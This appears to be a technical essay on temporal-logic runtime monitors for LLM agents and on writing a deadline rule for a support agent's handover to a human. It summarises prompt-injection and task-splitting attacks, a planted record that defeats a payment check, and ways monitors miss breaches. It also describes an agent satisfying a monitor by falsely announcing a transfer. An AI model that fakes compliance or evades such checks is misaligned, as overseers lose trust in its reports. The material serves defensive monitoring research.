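This formula belongs to a temporal logic that covers all possible runs of a system at once. AG means "at every moment of every run", and AF means "at some time from now on, whichever way the run continues". A system satisfies the formula exactly when each of its runs satisfies □(r → ◇c), so it expresses the eventual-compliance duty.

Nine of the 16 properties for the host agent and six of the 14 for sub-tasks have the same form, and none of these 15 contains a time limit. For example, the host agent must eventually work out what the user wants, every sub-task it starts must eventually produce a result, and every call to another agent must eventually get an answer. Allegrini and colleagues file some of these under "completeness" or "fairness" instead of "liveness", but the formulas have the same structure.

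They argue that the rule about working out what the user wants prevents a denial of service caused by endless ambiguity. The rule does exclude an agent that asks clarifying questions forever, but an agent could ask them for a year without breaking it.

They explain fairness as the requirement that every operation the host agent passes to somebody else must eventually end, either with a result or with a failure such as a timeout. A timeout needs a set length, so a designer who uses one to guarantee fairness has already chosen a deadline and could write it into the rule.

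Three other properties have a limit of one step. For instance, if a sub-task fails and has no fallback, it must next be waiting for a retry, in a final error state or cancelled. Once the sub-task takes its next step, a log can show whether it broke this rule. If the sub-task stays in the "failed" state, a monitor that reads only its changes of state never reports anything.

Some of the properties can also conflict. One requires that a sub-task being dispatched eventually starts, and another that a cancelled sub-task stays cancelled forever. If a user can cancel a sub-task during dispatch, the log "dispatching, cancelled" is a bad prefix for the two rules together, just as shredding the only copy was for the clinic. The designer probably doesn't want to count every such cancellation as a breach. The dispatch rule could list cancellation as an acceptable outcome, as a rule about fallbacks does.

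The list also includes the property that it is always possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies. Its formula, EF(Resp), is weaker than that description, because it requires only that at least one possible run contains a reply. A single logged reply proves the formula, even if the agent ignores every other customer.

### Obligations that are preconditions

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, check five rules that they call obligations. Each requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. With ◆ for "at some earlier time", the rule about deletion is

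□(deletion → ◆approval)

This is a precondition. A deletion without an earlier approval is a bad prefix, because no later approval can come before it, so the rule is a safety property. It is not a duty to respond, since nobody has to do anything after an approval. The corresponding duty to respond would be that every approved deletion eventually takes place:

□(approval → ◇deletion)

An agent that receives an approval and then does nothing keeps the first rule but breaks the second. Supervisors can quickly test any supposed obligation by asking whether an agent would break it by doing nothing. All five rules fail this test, so none of them is a duty to respond.

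Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of attacks and ran no agents themselves. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. In STAC, an attacker divides a harmful task into steps that look harmless one at a time. A program used keywords in each tool's name to convert calls to that tool into events. MonPoly, an existing monitor, then checked the events against rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends metric temporal logic with variables for people and objects.

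The monitor found at least one broken rule in 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%) and in 347 of 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). It also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these rules are suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

The false alarms occur because the user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore forbids every payment. On the banking tasks, where paying bills is the agent's job, the monitor raised an alarm in 79.2% of harmless runs.

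Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which the user and the agent exchange several messages. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 0.6%.

Kekatos and colleagues also found that AgentDojo, STAC and a third collection, R-Judge, record the order of events but not their times, so nobody can use these collections to test a deadline in minutes. They had to write their own logs for rules with time limits. Under one of these rules, an agent may export data only if the user gave consent less than 24 hours earlier. With consent at hour 0, an export at hour 12 is allowed and an export at hour 48 is a violation.

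This time limit restricts how old the consent can be when the agent exports something. The agent doesn't have to export anything before the consent expires, so the limit is not a deadline like the one in a bounded-response duty, which restricts the wait for a later event.

Preconditions are also the main examples in Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Their system, Agent-C, prevents violations instead of reporting them. It keeps a list of all tool calls with their inputs, their outputs and the state of the tools, for instance which customer an order belongs to. Developers write rules in a small language with words such as "before", "after" and "for all". While the model is still writing a tool call, Agent-C carries out these steps:

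1. It works out which call the model is proposing and looks up any facts about the tools that the rules refer to.
2. It translates the rules into logical constraints and uses a solver, a program that tests whether constraints can all be true together, to check whether the call would break a rule.
3. If it would, the model has to write the call again, with the rejected version made less likely.
4. This continues until the call obeys the rules or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

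One example rule lets an agent look up a customer's order only after confirming who the customer is. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The first rule is a precondition and the second restricts what a single call may contain, so neither is a duty to respond.

On the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, agents with Agent-C never broke a rule. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. The share of tasks the agents completed without breaking a rule also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

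Even with Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to complete about a quarter of the tasks, although it broke no rules. These failures weren't necessarily unanswered requests, but they show that an agent can meet every precondition and still not give customers what they ask for.

Kamath and colleagues count an agent as compliant only if the trace satisfies the rules after every step. This works for preconditions but not for duties to respond. Right after a customer asks for a human, no handover has happened yet, so the trace up to that point already breaks the duty if it is treated as complete. Agent-C also intervenes when the model proposes a call, so it does not intervene when an agent has stopped working and proposes none.

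### A request for erasure without a duty to erase

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies the same approach to the GDPR. Its monitor, C-Trace, sits between the agent and the language model and records messages, tool calls, consents and requests for erasure. A separate program, the *extractor*, marks which kinds of personal data each event contains, and the monitor determines which purpose the event serves. The monitor then lets the event through, removes data from it or blocks it.

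C-Trace has four rules:

- The agent needs earlier consent before it uses personal data, unless the company has another legal basis.
- It may use the data only for purposes that the company has declared.
- A tool call may contain only the kinds of data that its purpose requires.
- After a request for erasure, the agent may not disclose the person's identity again.

Kahani and colleagues point out that no later event can repair a breach of any of these rules. All four are therefore safety properties, and none is a duty to respond. Only the last one begins with a request:

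□(erasure(s) → □¬mentions(s))

Here s is the person, and the event called "erasure" is the person's request to have their data deleted. C-Trace has no type of event for the deletion itself. A company that keeps a customer's record forever satisfies this rule as long as its agent never mentions the customer again. But the duty in Article 17 is to erase the data without undue delay, and a monitor for it needs an event for the deletion and a limit on the delay.

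The rule may even interfere with deletion. C-Trace treats an event as a disclosure if it contains something that identifies the person, such as an email address. If tool calls count as events, the call that deletes alice@example.com from the customer database would break the rule, and the company would have to add an exception for it. Kahani and colleagues allow exceptions, but their examples are for purposes such as meeting legal obligations and preventing fraud.

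The tests of C-Trace covered retail, customer support, healthcare and banking, and used conversations designed to make the agent break a rule. With a perfect extractor, no attack succeeded. When the extractor had a 10% error rate for each kind of data, at most 12% of the attacks succeeded, and the monitor wrongly raised an alarm in at most 16% of cases.

### Tools that wait until the run ends

VIGIL, a monitor by Li and colleagues, has a rule language that includes duties to respond. It checks whether agents follow the documentation of *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. A language model translates the documentation into formal rules, and a solver then checks the agent's tool calls against them.

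The language has six basic forms. Three of them require something to happen after a trigger:

- *Response*: a certain event must follow every trigger at some later point.
- *Bounded response*: it must follow within the next ℓ events.
- *Resolution*: the last trigger in the run must be resolved by the end.

The limit for bounded response counts events instead of minutes, and the language has no deadlines in clock time. Like any step limit, this one can't catch an agent that crashes before reaching it, because the agent uses up no more steps.

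Li and colleagues describe all their rules as safety properties of finite traces. This fits the bad-prefix definition of safety for preconditions but not for the response form. Their monitor therefore judges only prohibitions and preconditions during the run, when it can still block a call.

They don't report how many of the rules in their tests were duties to respond. They give examples of four typical categories of rules: required inputs, approved destinations, checks before an action, and the quality of the final result. None of these examples is a duty to respond. One requires the agent to validate an archive before it removes the original files.

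Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation. VIGIL raised 77 alarms, of which 69 were correct. AgentSpec and Progent, two tools that judge each action when the agent proposes it, found 34 and 40 of the 72 violations, respectively. A language model that read the whole run found 48. In another 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34.

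Li and colleagues reported to NVIDIA, among other problems, an agent that kept resubmitting jobs to expensive processors after each failure. They attribute this to a missing liveness rule, but a limit on the number of retries would have stopped the agent. Such a limit is a safety property, because one retry too many proves a breach.

AgentSpy, by Bühler and colleagues, records system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. It also covers programs that the agent starts, so it can show what happens inside a script. A single forbidden call triggers an alarm at once, but AgentSpy can establish only at the end of a run that the agent has not met an obligation. It then reports a score, such as the share of a skill's files that the agent used, for a developer to judge.

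In its main test, AgentSpy ran agents on 77 tasks, three times each. Among the tasks that the agents solved every time, they did not use the developers' guidance in 17% of cases. An ordinary test of the result would have missed this. The duty to use the guidance applies from the start of the task rather than in response to a request, so it is closer to "hand over some case some day" than to "comply with every request".

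Bühler and colleagues compare their obligations with liveness properties and their prohibitions with safety properties. The comparison with liveness is right only for obligations without a deadline.

| Work | Duties to respond | Deadline | While a request is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegrini and colleagues | 15 of 30 properties | None | No verdict, as the rules describe a model |
| Kamath and colleagues | None in the two main examples | None | Allows any call that breaks no rule |
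| Kahani and colleagues | 0 of 4 rules | None | Lets any event through that breaks no rule |
| Li and colleagues | 3 of 6 forms in the language | In one form, counted in events | Judges open obligations when the run ends |
| Kekatos and colleagues | 0 of 5 obligations | None | No rule is ever pending |
| Bühler and colleagues | An obligation to use guidance, not triggered by a request | None | Gives a score when the run ends |

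A company could therefore use several of these monitors together and still get no report about a customer who has waited three days, as long as the run continues.

### Errors in the logic and errors in the events

A monitor can give a wrong verdict because its formula doesn't express the duty, as with the rule on erasure. It can also have the right formula but wrongly identify which events count as requests or as compliance. The published tests suggest that these identification errors are hard to avoid, even when the formula is simple.

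The results for C-Trace most clearly separate the effect of the rules from that of the extractor. With the same rules throughout, up to 12% of attacks succeeded when the extractor made errors, and none succeeded when it didn't. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar pattern. They checked the STAC attacks with four different monitors, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, and all four found the same 347 violations. But when they changed how they mapped tool names to events, the share of attacks detected varied between 61.7% and 73.1%.

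Kekatos and colleagues first treated any tool name containing "ack" (as in "acknowledge") as an approval, but the same letters occur in the names of unrelated Slack tools. After they corrected this mistake and a similar one, the share of successful AgentDojo attacks that they detected rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Even with the corrected list, the monitor counts a call to any tool with "confirm" or "double_check" in its name as an approval, unless the name shows that the tool only reads data. In one STAC example, the agent calls "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes the data. The monitor raises no alarm, even though the log shows only that the agent called the tool, not that a person agreed.

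With a duty to respond, a monitor can make four mistakes of this kind.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| It overlooks a request | It misses a breach |
| It takes something else for a request | It may raise a false alarm |
| It overlooks compliance | It may raise a false alarm |
| It takes something else for compliance | It may miss a breach |

Suppose a monitor for the 10-minute rule recognises 90% of requests and, when no human has answered, wrongly finds a handover in 20% of cases. If these mistakes are independent, it reports only 72% of the breaches (0.9 × 0.8). It misses the rest because its log is wrong, though it is still violation-complete with respect to that log.

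One false report of compliance can also hide several breaches. If three customers are waiting and the agent wrongly reports one handover, the simple monitor that stores only the oldest request time stops tracking all three requests.

The agent can exploit this if its own words count as compliance. If c means that the agent writes "I have transferred you to a colleague", it satisfies both the eventual-compliance duty and the 10-minute rule by writing that sentence, whether or not it transfers anybody. The company has to change what counts as c, because improving the formula doesn't help when the agent has already satisfied it.

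The same problem can arise without any deception. Allegrini and colleagues say that one of their properties requires tool calls to "eventually succeed", but its formula requires only a response, and an error message is also a response. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, an agent has to find invented references in a bibliography. It starts the search script that the guidance recommends, but the script fails because a component is missing. The agent would satisfy a rule that requires only starting the script, although it never got a search result from the script.

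Other mistakes arise when the monitor can't observe the relevant action. VIGIL missed a violation in which a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, because the log contained only the call that started the script. AgentSpy follows the system calls of every program, so it could have recorded the deletion, but system calls don't show whether a customer has reached a human.

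Translating rules from ordinary language can also introduce errors. In one of VIGIL's false alarms, the documentation restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

VIGIL's method of translation could also fail to show that a duty to respond was broken, because the language model can use only actions that occur in the run being checked. If the agent never hands over a case, the log contains no handover from which to build the rule. Li and colleagues' formal definition treats a missing action as one that didn't happen, which would correctly show a breach. But their software reports clauses that it can't match to the log as "unsupported", so a supervisor should treat an unsupported duty to respond as a possible breach. A fixed list of events, written before the run, avoids the problem.

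Two of the monitors guard against false compliance. C-Trace records consent only when it comes from the company's own consent system, so a message from a customer or attacker saying "I already consented yesterday" is not recorded as consent. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allows payments only to recipients who already appear in the account's records. A single planted line that looked like such a record defeated the rule in 94% of the payments it would otherwise have flagged. When they accepted only records returned by a lookup the agent had made, the same attack never worked.

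For a handover, the log should therefore record c when the chat system reports that a human has joined this customer's conversation. The agent's own announcement should count as other work.

### A specification for the support agent

The support agent needs a rule that covers its whole duty, which is to acknowledge each request for a human within 5 minutes, connect the customer to a human within 10, and leave nobody waiting when its run ends. Each event in the rule needs a definition and a source that the agent does not control.

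| Event | What counts | Who records it |
|---|---|---|
| Request (r) | The customer presses "talk to a human" or asks for one in a message | The chat system |
| Acknowledgement (a) | The customer receives a message that confirms the request | The chat system |
| Compliance (c) | A human writes to the customer | The chat system |
| Heartbeat (h) | A full minute has passed | A separate clock |
| End of run (e) | The agent has stopped and nobody will restart it | The program that starts the agent |

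All events except h and e carry the customer's name, and the monitor checks each customer separately. The specification has four parts:

1. *Acknowledgement deadline*: □(r → ◇≤5 a)
2. *Completion deadline*: □(r → ◇≤10 c)
3. *Heartbeat*: the clock adds h to the log every minute, and a second clock alerts the supervisor if h is more than a minute late.
4. *End-of-run check*: □(r → (¬e U c))

The heartbeat needs the second clock because a formula such as □(h → ◇≤1 h) would not show that the heartbeat had stopped. The operator ◇≤1 includes the present moment, so each heartbeat would satisfy the requirement it creates.

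In the following run, six customers ask for a human before the agent stops for good at minute 30.

| Customer | Asks | Acknowledgement | Human writes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 6 | None |
| Ben | 4 | None | 12 | No acknowledgement (minute 10) |
| Carla | 8 | 9 | Never | No handover (minute 19), unanswered at the end (minute 30) |
| Dev | 15, but the chat system doesn't recognise the request | None | Never | None |
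| Eva | 16 | 17 | Never, though the agent announces a transfer at minute 18 | No handover (minute 27), unanswered at the end (minute 30) |
| Femi | 24 | 25 | Never | Unanswered at the end (minute 30) |

The acknowledgement deadline gives the earliest warning. If the agent had crashed as soon as Ben asked, the supervisor would have known at minute 10, five minutes before the completion deadline. But this deadline doesn't help Carla, because the agent acknowledges her request and then does nothing more.

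A monitor that checks the completion deadline reports violations for Carla and Eva, but not for Femi, who has waited only 6 minutes when the run ends. If the agent's announcement at minute 18 counted as compliance, there would be no reports about Eva.

The heartbeat lets the monitor report breaches on time, though it does not detect them itself. Carla's deadline passes after minute 18, and the next event apart from heartbeats is Femi's request at minute 24, so without the heartbeat the report about Carla would come 5 minutes later. The heartbeat does not show whether the agent is working.

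The end-of-run check finds every recorded request that is still unanswered, including Femi's. It also keeps tracking the duty towards Carla and Eva after their deadlines, because a late handover at minute 28 would still prevent the second report. The check finds nothing if the run never ends, so an agent that stays in service for years needs the same check whenever a customer's case closes.

The monitor should keep the report about Femi separate from reports of missed deadlines, because an operator who stopped the agent at minute 30 may be responsible for the missing answer.

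The company can also use the deadlines to help customers directly. Agent-C and C-Trace can block an agent's actions, but they don't put a customer in touch with a human when the agent does nothing. With a timer, the chat system could place Carla in the queue for human staff at minute 18, whatever the agent is doing. She might still wait too long if nobody is on duty, but the monitor would then report a missed completion deadline, because only a message from a human meets it.

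None of the four parts detects Dev's case. He asked for a human in words that the chat system didn't recognise, so the log contains no request and satisfies every formula. To find such cases, somebody has to read a random sample of the conversations in which the system found no request. If 1% of these conversations contain an overlooked request, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The company can then improve how it recognises requests, but Dev's conversation will probably not be in the sample.
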